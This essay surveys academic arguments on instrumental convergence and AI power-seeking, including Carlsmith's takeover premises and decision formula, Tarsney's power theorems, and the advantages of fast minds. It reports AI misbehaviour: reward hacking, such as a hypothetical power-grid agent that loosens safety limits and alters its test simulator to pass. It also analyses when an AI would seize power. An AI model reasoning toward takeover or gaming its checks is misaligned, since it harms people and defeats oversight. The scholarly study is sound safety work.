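Gallow's most questionable assumption is that one world's score gives no information about another's. In real goals, the scores are related. A paperclip maximiser gives similar scores to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, however much they differ in other ways. A mother prefers nearly every world in which her children are well to nearly every world in which they aren't. Agents like these can often use the same resources to reach many of the worlds they like. Gallow's model almost never produces such agents, so his failure to find a bias towards resources is weak evidence about them.

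### Whether rationality requires keeping one's goals

Gallow showed that an agent is likely to keep its desires in some decisions. Omohundro and Bostrom made the stronger claim that rational agents generally have reason to preserve their goals, since an agent with new goals would stop promoting its old ones.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality.

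According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons a goal and stops pursuing it doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. For example, suppose a runner trains for a marathon in December, drops the goal in January and doesn't train in February. She took the means to her goal while she had it, and by February she no longer has a goal that requires training.

Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which someone has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view on which this person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. One objection is that this view treats all three options alike. If dropping the end is less acceptable than the other two, the runner's change of heart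 is harder to defend.

A more direct reply is that when she decides in January, she still wants to run the marathon and can see that she won't run it if she gives up the goal. Keeping the goal therefore looks like a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues answer that by the time she fails to run the marathon, running it is no longer her goal.

That answer works only if her present goal doesn't concern what happens after she loses it, and many human goals do. A mother who wants her children to be safe in twenty years wants this whether or not she will still care about them then, and she would refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to them. An agent that judges the future by its present desires will likewise usually have reason to protect those desires. But Southan and colleagues are right that an agent could have a goal without caring what happens once the goal is gone.

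### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent's utility function is drawn at random and that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function, much as in Turner and colleagues' relabellings. He also assumes that every region of possible utility functions has some chance of coming up, and that the agent has no chance of being indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

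He then considers an agent that must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every way of generating utility functions that meets the three assumptions.

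The simplest kind of power is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose one café serves tea and another serves tea and coffee. A random agent that is never indifferent between the drinks prefers coffee half the time, in which case it chooses the second café. If it prefers tea, both cafés are equally good and it picks at random. Overall, it chooses the second café 75% of the time.

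Tarsney's first proposition is that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent never does worse with the larger set, because it can still choose anything in the smaller one. To show that it sometimes does better, he treats lotteries as points in space. An agent can randomise between its strategies, so the smaller set has no gaps or dents, and a flat surface can separate it from any extra lottery in the larger set. This surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so there is some chance that the agent has one of them.

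A stronger relation, interiority, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes with equal probabilities that it cannot change, and then gains the ability to move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes, a case Tarsney excludes, it can now move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney uses this idea to prove his second proposition, that interiority is absolutely convergent, by taking the best lottery in the smaller set and improving it slightly in the same way.

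Even when convergence is absolute, an agent may want the extra power only slightly. If the three outcomes are worth 0, ½ and 1, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst to the best raises expected utility only from 0.50 to 0.51. The agent would risk the worst outcome to gain this ability only if the risk were below about 2%.

Survival and free information follow as special cases, with some idealisation. A dead agent can do nothing more, so death leaves it only one lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. The argument fails when death achieves something, as for a soldier who dies shielding comrades from a grenade. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it never removes a lottery and may add some. Money, energy and computing power may also extend an agent's options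 in every direction, though Tarsney thinks this takes more idealisation.

### Swapping the outcomes

Inclusion and interiority apply only when the more powerful position offers every lottery the other does. Tarsney therefore considers permuted inclusion, which allows the outcomes to differ. One position has more power in this sense if its lotteries include a copy of the other's with some outcomes swapped, plus at least one more lottery. His third proposition is that this kind of power is weakly but not strictly convergent.

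The weak result follows from symmetry. Swapping outcomes does not affect how likely a random agent is to favour a set of lotteries, and adding lotteries cannot make the best one worse. To show that the strict result fails, Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and every agent that prefers the second goes down. The two choices are equally likely, because the extra lottery only helps agents that would go down anyway.

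Tarsney shows that combining the swap with interiority restores strict convergence.

| How the more powerful position differs | How a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it adds lotteries to the other set | More often than not |
| Interiority: it extends the other set in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion: it adds lotteries to a swapped copy | At least half the time |
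| Permuted interiority: it extends a swapped copy in every direction | More often than not |

### Choices that power does not rank

None of these relations ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could be convergent under his assumptions. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves the other nine at about 8% each.

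An agent that is content with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome. In the second position, it would still get that outcome about 8% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. We can't say which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

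This proves only that some pairs have no ranking. Tarsney separately expects that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options of real agents, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, the woman choosing between the job and the firm might get rich from the firm, but only the job guarantees her a modest income. None of the four relations ranks these choices, so we have to start from what she wants to predict which she will choose.

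The rankings also become scarcer if agents care how outcomes come about, as Sia can. Someone who minds stealing sees wealth from theft and wealth from work as different outcomes, so a life of crime no longer offers them everything an honest life does, even if it brings more money. Tarsney acknowledges that an aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that the weaker forms might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But an observer does know something about whether a human-like agent is likely to dislike seeking power.

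### Extreme and moderate resources

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) sees a related problem in Bostrom's argument, which requires that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the claim needs an alternative to compare against. Doing nothing can't be the standard comparison, because it is sometimes the best means to a goal, as when a job applicant is certain of an offer unless they annoy the committee by following up. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

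Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two. Sharadin compares it with the claim that, whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. Brett is a threat only if he is likely to face that choice. The danger would arise in many more situations if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but Sharadin argues that they aren't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. He also argues that allowing for goals that can be achieved to a degree doesn't rescue Bostrom's argument.

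A defender could reply that most of the goals we should expect a superintelligence to have require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to expect this, and that the reply abandons Bostrom's attempt to argue without knowing the agent's goals. This is a good objection to a claim about nearly all goals, but an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would still be dangerous, because it can always use more resources. Even a modest goal can become open-ended if the agent keeps trying to be more certain that it has succeeded, like Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips.

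### Close to absolute power

Tarsney's results are more useful for predicting what agents will do if they could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, including all those it could choose before. If it cares only about outcomes, it could not do better in any other position, whatever its goals. For example, someone who wants a quiet life could use absolute power to arrange one. Unlike a claim about most randomly chosen goals, this result also holds for an agent whose goals we know.

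Nobody is likely to have literally absolute power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. The difficulty of ranking real options therefore matters less when one of them offers nearly absolute power.

An ordinary person has no such option. If a teacher runs for parliament and wins, she gains some influence over laws but loses much of her privacy and her time for teaching. Other politicians can still block her. Knowing that power is useful tells us little about whether she will run. Even the most powerful people today face limits of this kind. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little about AI agents in a world with many competing powers.

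An agent far ahead of everyone else might be able to reach a position where it could get nearly everything other people can, and much that they can't. The thesis would then predict its behaviour better, even if its goals were as ordinary as the teacher's. Whether thinking faster could put a human-like agent that far ahead is a separate question. Tarsney also allows that an agent might decline near-absolute power if its prospects were already very good or if seeking power had too many drawbacks. For a human-like agent, those drawbacks could include having to do things it considers wrong.

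An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will all accept whatever topping any one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, however, one agent's power to get its way depends at least partly on the others' inability to stop it. Even then, an agent may not go as far as it could. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may also care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

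## When taking power would be worth it to an agent

Tarsney's agents choose between positions that are already open to them, so they gain power by picking the more powerful one. In practice, an agent usually has to try for power and may fail. Trying may require the agent to do things it dislikes, and it risks losing what it would have had if it hadn't tried. Whether an agent would attempt a takeover depends on how these downsides compare with what it expects to gain.

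### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for worrying about takeover into six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070 if the earlier ones did. The last column shows his estimates multiplied together.

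| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
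| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He was not confident in these figures. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he worried that most people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

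He gave the third premise only 40% partly because he thought that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be safe, but it would do so only under a particular combination of incentives. He also expected smaller incidents to give people some warning before any system did $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But he doubted that every developer would be careful or that countries would coordinate well. He thought humanity would more likely than not keep control even after damage on that scale.

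Thorstad criticizes the premises about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether unsafe ones would seek power, since both rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith later agreed that he had been too vague here. An AI may have some reason to seek power, but that does not mean it has more reason to do so than to do anything else.

### What an agent would have to be like

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith described the conditions under which an AI would try to take power. It has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and taking power has to be among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for power to be useful. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no use for extra computers that would take it a week to hack into.

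Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already met many of these conditions, at least weakly, because companies want systems that can carry out complicated tasks in the world. He was less sure about time horizons. Helping a company grow over five years requires some patience, but few customers need an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI might still come to care about it by accident, for example by learning to avoid harm and then applying this to harm centuries from now.

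Most adults can plan and care about the future, but they don't attempt takeovers. The remaining condition is that taking power must look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie to do it, and if she succeeded, she would have to leave the country and live under a false name. Her alternative is to keep her current job, which she may or may not like.

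### The odds an agent would need

We can write this framework as a formula, although Carlsmith did not do so himself. An agent attempts a takeover if

*p*·*V* + (1 − *p*)·*F* − *M* > *C*

Here *p* is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, *V* is the value it places on succeeding, and *F* is the value it places on trying and failing. *M* is its aversion to the means it would have to use, such as lying or violence. *C* is the value of its best cooperative option, which for the employee is keeping her job. The formula subtracts *M* whether or not the attempt succeeds, because the agent will have used those means even if it fails.

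Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*V* − *F*) > *C* + *M* − *F*. If the agent prefers success to failure, we can divide both sides by *V* − *F* to find the chance of success it would need to exceed:

*p*\* = (*C* + *M* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*)

If we set the value of success at 1 and failure at 0, the threshold simplifies to *C* + *M*. The table gives four cases, with illustrative numbers that do not describe any real person or AI system.

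| Agent | *C* | *M* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented, no scruples | 0.7 | 0 | 70% |
| Contented, some scruples | 0.7 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Contented, strong scruples | 0.7 | 0.5 | Would never try |
| Insatiable, no scruples | 0.01 | 0 | 1% |

For the contented agent with strong scruples, the formula gives a threshold of 120%, so it would refuse even if success were certain. Scruples also restrain the insatiable agent. If its *M* rose to 0.5, it would need a 51% chance of success instead of 1%.

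Suppose that getting caught is worth 0 to the employee and living on the run with $10 million is worth 1. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, so she steals only if *C* + *M* is below 0.5. If her present life is worth 0.6, she doesn't steal even if she has no scruples.

Making failure worse also raises the threshold. If *F* falls from 0 to −1 and nothing else changes, the contented agent without scruples needs an 85% chance of success instead of 70%, and the insatiable one needs just over 50% instead of 1%. Carlsmith nevertheless urged great care about using punishment to keep AI systems safe, for ethical and practical reasons.

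He was more positive about changing the other terms. Better security lowers *p*, training can raise *M*, and giving an AI more of what it wants raises *C*. Societies prevent crime similarly. Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and locks and police make theft less likely to succeed. Neither the teaching nor the security has to be perfect, because a person who is only moderately honest will usually leave a well-guarded shop alone.

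The formula leaves out some human motives. Carlsmith noted that a person may turn down an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy. That objection depends on the whole set of options, so it does not fit neatly into any one term of the formula. Someone might also never think of attempting a takeover, and so never weigh its costs and benefits.

### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith used his framework to explain why older arguments paid so little attention to these drawbacks. They usually imagined a superintelligence with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to achieve complete world domination. If such an agent is almost certain to succeed, *p* is close to 1 and the value of failure hardly matters. If it also has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it objects to, so *M* is small. The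 decision then depends only on whether *V* is greater than *C*.

An agent in this position needs very little ambition to take over. If cooperating were worth 0.99 to it, it would still take over for the last 0.01. Even Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips would be ambitious enough.

A high chance of success and a wide choice of methods usually go together, but they affect different terms. An agent whose only sure route to power involved killing people might still refuse because of *M*. Carlsmith also doubted that an AI could always find a way round its scruples. Developers might block most routes by making it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking, anything people would disapprove of at the time, and takeover itself. They may not have enough control over an AI's motives to do this.

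*V* may also be lower than *C*. Someone who strongly dislikes the idea of ruling the world would refuse however good the odds were. Tarsney points out that a person could use absolute power to arrange a quiet life, but this would not persuade someone who objects to having such power over others, even if they never use it.

Carlsmith thought it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI progress were very fast, but he did not think it inevitable. Developers could use the slightly weaker AI systems that already existed to guard against the superintelligence, and rival projects would have powerful systems too. He was less hopeful about preventing several AI systems from being able to take over together. They would have to coordinate, and sharing control would reduce *V* for each. But people who relied on some AI systems to restrain others would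 be in serious trouble if the systems they relied on joined the others.

### Flawed rewards and wrong lessons

The formula does not specify what values AI systems will have. The usual reason for expecting dangerous values, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, is that developers will deploy AI systems whose goals differ from what people want, and that these systems will seek power to the point of catastrophe.

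Developers may reward the wrong thing. Researchers once rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Russell imagined a more serious case, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so it can run more medical trials.

An agent may also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. Developers may not notice such goals in a complicated system, especially if it has a reason to hide them.

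Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen, but doubts they will be large enough to threaten humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be a threat, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people (a very low *M*) or want something else so much that it outweighed this concern (a *V* far above *C*). He argues that the agents in the examples were simple, and that systems with a broad understanding of human life are less likely to make such mistakes.

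He tested this by asking GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, explaining that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but the answer doesn't show what a system would do if it had the power to carry the plan out. Thorstad also gave the model its flawed goal in a message, after OpenAI had finished training it to be helpful and harmless, whereas the argument from misalignment is mainly about flaws in the training itself. A system could understand why people object to a plan and still have learned to value something else more.

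In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc agrees with Thorstad that the published examples are minor. Svarc was responding to Cappelen and colleagues, who had cited a collection of cases in which AI systems learned the wrong goal. In one, a language model asks an unnecessary question before working out a simple sum. The researchers who collected the cases had designed many of them to show the problem, so we can learn little from the collection about how common the problem is. Svarc allows that later tests of language models may provide more worrying evidence. But defenders would still have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best overall plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

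Real accidents are also hard to interpret, because only some of them are evidence about an AI's goals. An AI that deletes a customer's files may have a bad goal, or it may have made a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends checking whether the designers specified the wrong objective, the system failed to learn the right behaviour, or the system carried out its task badly.

### Small errors and strong optimisers

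A small error in an agent's goals can have large effects. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless, but ask what would happen if the agent became much more capable while its objective stayed the same.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designers have preferences over outcomes, but the agent maximises a proxy that contains only limited information about those preferences. The proxy scores only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. They compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One runs on an untrained neural network, so it probably falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random objective, so it rearranges the world in ways that are likely to be disastrous for people. They call an agent's performance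 catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two robots.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information the proxy must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to identify. The designers need more than one because they don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. If it can bring about only one in a million outcomes, they would have to identify about a million safe ones, on average, to find one it could bring about.

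Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that manages software for a power grid. They suggest that specifying outcomes would be impractical because describing one could take terabytes and the designers might need to list millions or billions. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, and the minimum for a million is about a megabyte. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among the outcomes in the model.

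The theorem also assumes that an agent learns nothing about how good one outcome is from knowing how good another is, much as Gallow assumed about Sia's desires. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They extend the theorem to agents that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that the designers' task would probably still be too large. Real learners also generalise between groups. A child who learns not to steal toys, for example, does not have to learn separately not to steal bicycles.

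The power grid example shows how an ordinary objective could go wrong. The agent gets a higher reward for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every other trick in advance.

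A blackout would still fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring the difference by comparing an agent's results with two reference points: how things would have gone without the agent, and how they would go if events had no connection to what people want. If these are worth 100 and 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the total to 99.99, whereas one that lowers it to 20 has undone most of what people had built or benefited from. This makes Thorstad's distinction between small and catastrophic errors more exact, but it does not show which kind real systems will make.

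The March paper weakens one part of his reply. It proves that an agent with limited capabilities can be better than no useful agent at all, even if its proxy contains very little information about what people want. We should therefore expect many harmless failures from today's weaker systems whether or not stronger ones would be dangerous, so we can infer little about that danger from the harmless record.

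Thorstad can answer that more capable systems also understand people better. This matters only if their understanding changes what they pursue, which the model rules out by keeping the objective fixed. The disagreement is therefore about whether greater capability also improves AI systems' goals or only makes the systems better at pursuing flawed ones. The theorem cannot settle this. It also covers only agents that care about nothing but outcomes (*M* = 0 in the formula), so it does not describe a person who would refuse to lie whatever the benefits.

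### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Some defenders of the thesis think we can predict danger without knowing how an AI gets its goals. They imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as building a working emulation of a human brain. They expect that carrying out nearly any of these plans would kill everyone, and conclude that the danger comes from the task itself.

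Turner, who proved several of the power-seeking theorems, rejected this argument in 2026. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what helps with most goals, whereas this argument is about most successful plans. Both claims need an assumption about how the agent chooses. For example, someone in a corridor may have time to reach only the apples behind one door or the bananas behind another, but the building's layout doesn't determine which fruit they prefer.

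Suppose an AI's most effective plan has a 95% chance of success but endangers people, while its best safe plan has an 80% chance. The world determines the 15-point difference, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance depends on how it makes decisions, especially on how much it minds endangering people. Turner allowed that training a system very hard for success might make it choose dangerous plans, and was not arguing that advanced AI would be safe.

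One reply to Turner uses an analogy with gas. Suppose gas can move freely between two equal containers, and someone slides a door shut between them. Neither side will end up with more than 55% of the molecules, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every molecule could open and close the door at the right moments to produce an uneven result. But when an ordinary person closes the door, counting the arrangements explains the outcome well enough.

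Counting plans would be similarly useful if developers had almost no influence over which plans an AI chose, but they have some, since they can penalise a system for lying or breaking rules during training. Turner is right that we cannot predict what an AI will do from the number of dangerous plans alone. The defenders may still be right that developers' influence is too weak, but showing this requires evidence about training.

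### Trade and law

Another objection is that these arguments underestimate how much an agent can get by cooperating. Most people want money and houses, and they usually get them by working and trading because theft is risky and makes enemies. Law allows people with conflicting aims to get much of what they want without fighting, and it could do the same for AI systems. If powerful agents with different values always tried to overthrow one another, there would have been far more attempted takeovers in history.

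Trade raises *C* in the formula, and law enforcement lowers both *p* and *F*. How much trade raises *C* depends on what the agent wants. Suppose an agent owns 1% of the world's resources, and doubling its resources always doubles their value to it. If owning everything is worth 1 and owning nothing is worth 0, then *C* is 0.01, as it is for the insatiable agent in the table. For a person with the same holdings, *C* might be 0.9 or higher, because a first house usually matters much more than a tenth house. Svarc makes a similar point about a father who needs some resources to look after his children but would not always be better off with more.

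The objection is therefore strongest for agents that are fairly easy to satisfy, as many people are. It also depends on everyone facing substantial risk if they try to take what they want. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith argued that an agent's reasons to cooperate depend on its power relative to everyone else's, and thought it unwise to rely on those reasons if AI systems became much more powerful than humans. Laws and police could become more effective as AI improved, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but they would have to keep up with the agents they were meant to restrain.

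Trade can also be a route to power, and Carlsmith noted that an AI might gain much of its influence peacefully by selling valuable goods and services. It could do this without overcoming any aversion to lying or violence, and for a long time it might look no different from an honest business. In the table, the contented agent without scruples would keep trading if a takeover had a 60% chance of success, but would attempt one at 80%. A speed-up could raise a human-like agent's chance of success from 60% to 80% without first changing what it wants.

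## How much power speed alone would give a human-like mind

Thinking faster improves an agent's chance of taking power only if the extra thought lets it do things that other people can't do or can't stop in time. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, believed that extra thought could do this. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a mind confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of its own time, the mind could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. If this took the mind five years, less than three minutes would pass for its masters.

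Vinge called a human-like mind that is only faster weakly superhuman, and he expected far more from better-designed minds. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought a merely fast mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But at a million times normal speed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking time, and it could work out a plan in under an hour that would take a century at normal speed.

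Bostrom's mailing-list post *Genius dogs* (1997) gives a half-serious answer to the question about dogs. Anyone with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, one simple step after another. A fast enough person could therefore run a superintelligent program. Twenty uploaded poodles could do the same if they had learned to press a paw in response to coloured lights and a majority vote overruled any dog that made a mistake.

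The poodles would supply only speed, and someone else would have to write the program. People can write programs, invent notation and build on their earlier written work, so a thousand years of human thought could achieve a great deal. It is harder to say how much one person could achieve in that time without colleagues or experiments, because nobody has done it.

### A year in half a minute

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. His simplest example was an emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he wrote that at 10,000 times normal speed such an emulation would need only seconds to read a book and an afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could order a replacement, read a couple of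 scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed. A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes, not the several hours Bostrom described.

| Speed-up factor | Calendar time for a year of thought | Thought per calendar day | How long one second feels | What a 1 GHz computer feels like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years | 17 minutes | 1 MHz |
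| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years | 2.8 hours | 100 kHz |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 12 days | 1 kHz |

The last column matters because an accelerated agent's tools still run at normal speed. One popular version of the thought experiment imagines waking up as a mind that runs a million times faster than normal. The room is dark because no graphics chip can draw pictures quickly enough. A program that compiles in half a minute feels to the mind like it takes about a year. Engineering is too slow to be practical, but the mind can still read and write quickly, so it studies psychology, marketing and the history of religion, and writes books to win people over. At one book per year of its own time, it would finish a million books in a calendar year.

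Its readers would still read at the usual speed. If someone took ten hours to read one of these books, the author would experience a wait of more than 1,100 years before learning whether the book had worked.

Some people who warn about AI show slow-motion film of a railway platform, where the passengers look almost as still as plants, and ask viewers to imagine AI systems making decisions ten million times faster than people for a whole year. Film shot at 1,300 frames per second and played back at 50 slows people down by a factor of only 26, so the contrast between people and such AI systems would be far more extreme.

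According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, computer components could run ten million times faster than neurons. However, a mind running on them might not speed up by as much, because a computer may need a vast number of operations to imitate what one neuron does. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that running an emulation at normal speed would take between 10^18 and 10^25 calculations per second. Running it a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as many, and the computer would have to get rid of the resulting heat.

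### Waiting for everything else

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster. Computer scientists use it to work out the benefit of adding processors, but it applies equally well to thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project, and an agent thinks *n* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. An infinitely fast thinker would still need the year of waiting, so the project would go only ten times faster.

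| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up at 10× | Speed-up at 1,000× | Speed-up at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

When 90% of the work is thinking, going from a thousand to a million times normal speed gains almost nothing. The higher speed helps only in work that is nearly all thought, such as pure mathematics.

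The law assumes that the project stays the same. An agent with centuries to think could redesign it, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully, running many at once or replacing some with calculation. But the agent can't always work out by thought alone whether a new drug is toxic, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, examined the causes of such delays in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). Large machines respond slowly, so a fast controller works best with small devices close by. Making the machines move faster takes far more energy, since a drone flying 100 times faster has 10,000 times the kinetic energy. Communication is already close to its limit, the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 53 milliseconds to get from London to New York and back, which would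 feel like nearly 15 hours to a mind running a million times faster than normal. A fast agent also has to wait for the information its decisions depend on.

People cause delays too. Sandberg noted that the slowest participant in a conversation sets its pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. But an agent running at a thousand times normal speed could hold a hundred conversations at once and still have ten times as long as each person to think about what to say. It could look up each person beforehand and drop anyone who seemed impossible to persuade. A human-like agent might struggle to keep track of a hundred conversations, but it would have time to take notes.

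Even a small speed-up can matter when the agent has rivals. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Moscow and Washington, which would give an agent running at 10,000 times normal speed seven subjective months to consider its response. Amdahl's law may limit such an agent to finishing most projects ten times sooner, but that would still put it far ahead of an equally skilled competitor.

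### A year in a sealed room

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that a time chamber from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* would change the world very little. The chamber opens once a day, and a year passes inside it between openings, so its speed-up factor is 365. Gwern used it to test whether extra time is so valuable that people would pay a great deal for it.

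The people inside still age a year, so the chamber doesn't lengthen their lives. They have only what they carry in until the door opens. If a laptop breaks or a project needs a missing part, they may have to wait months for a replacement. A small group of researchers could also spend the year agreeing on a mistaken view of the problem, with nobody outside to correct them. The chamber would be most useful for work that is more valuable when finished early and needs little from outside. A hedge fund might send in its analysts, and Google might send in programmers to clear a backlog of bugs, although their work would still need testing in the real world afterwards.

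Gwern thought that people who doubt the value of fast minds were picturing something like this chamber. An emulation would avoid its worst features in four ways:

- It could stay connected to the internet. A web page that loads in a second would take about six minutes at a factor of 365, but the emulation could do something else in the meantime, or slow itself down to normal speed.
- It would use the outside world's power stations and factories, so it wouldn't have to bring its own supplies.
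- It could add to or alter its own mind in ways that a person can't.
- It would not age, so it could take twelve PhDs without using up the best years of its life.

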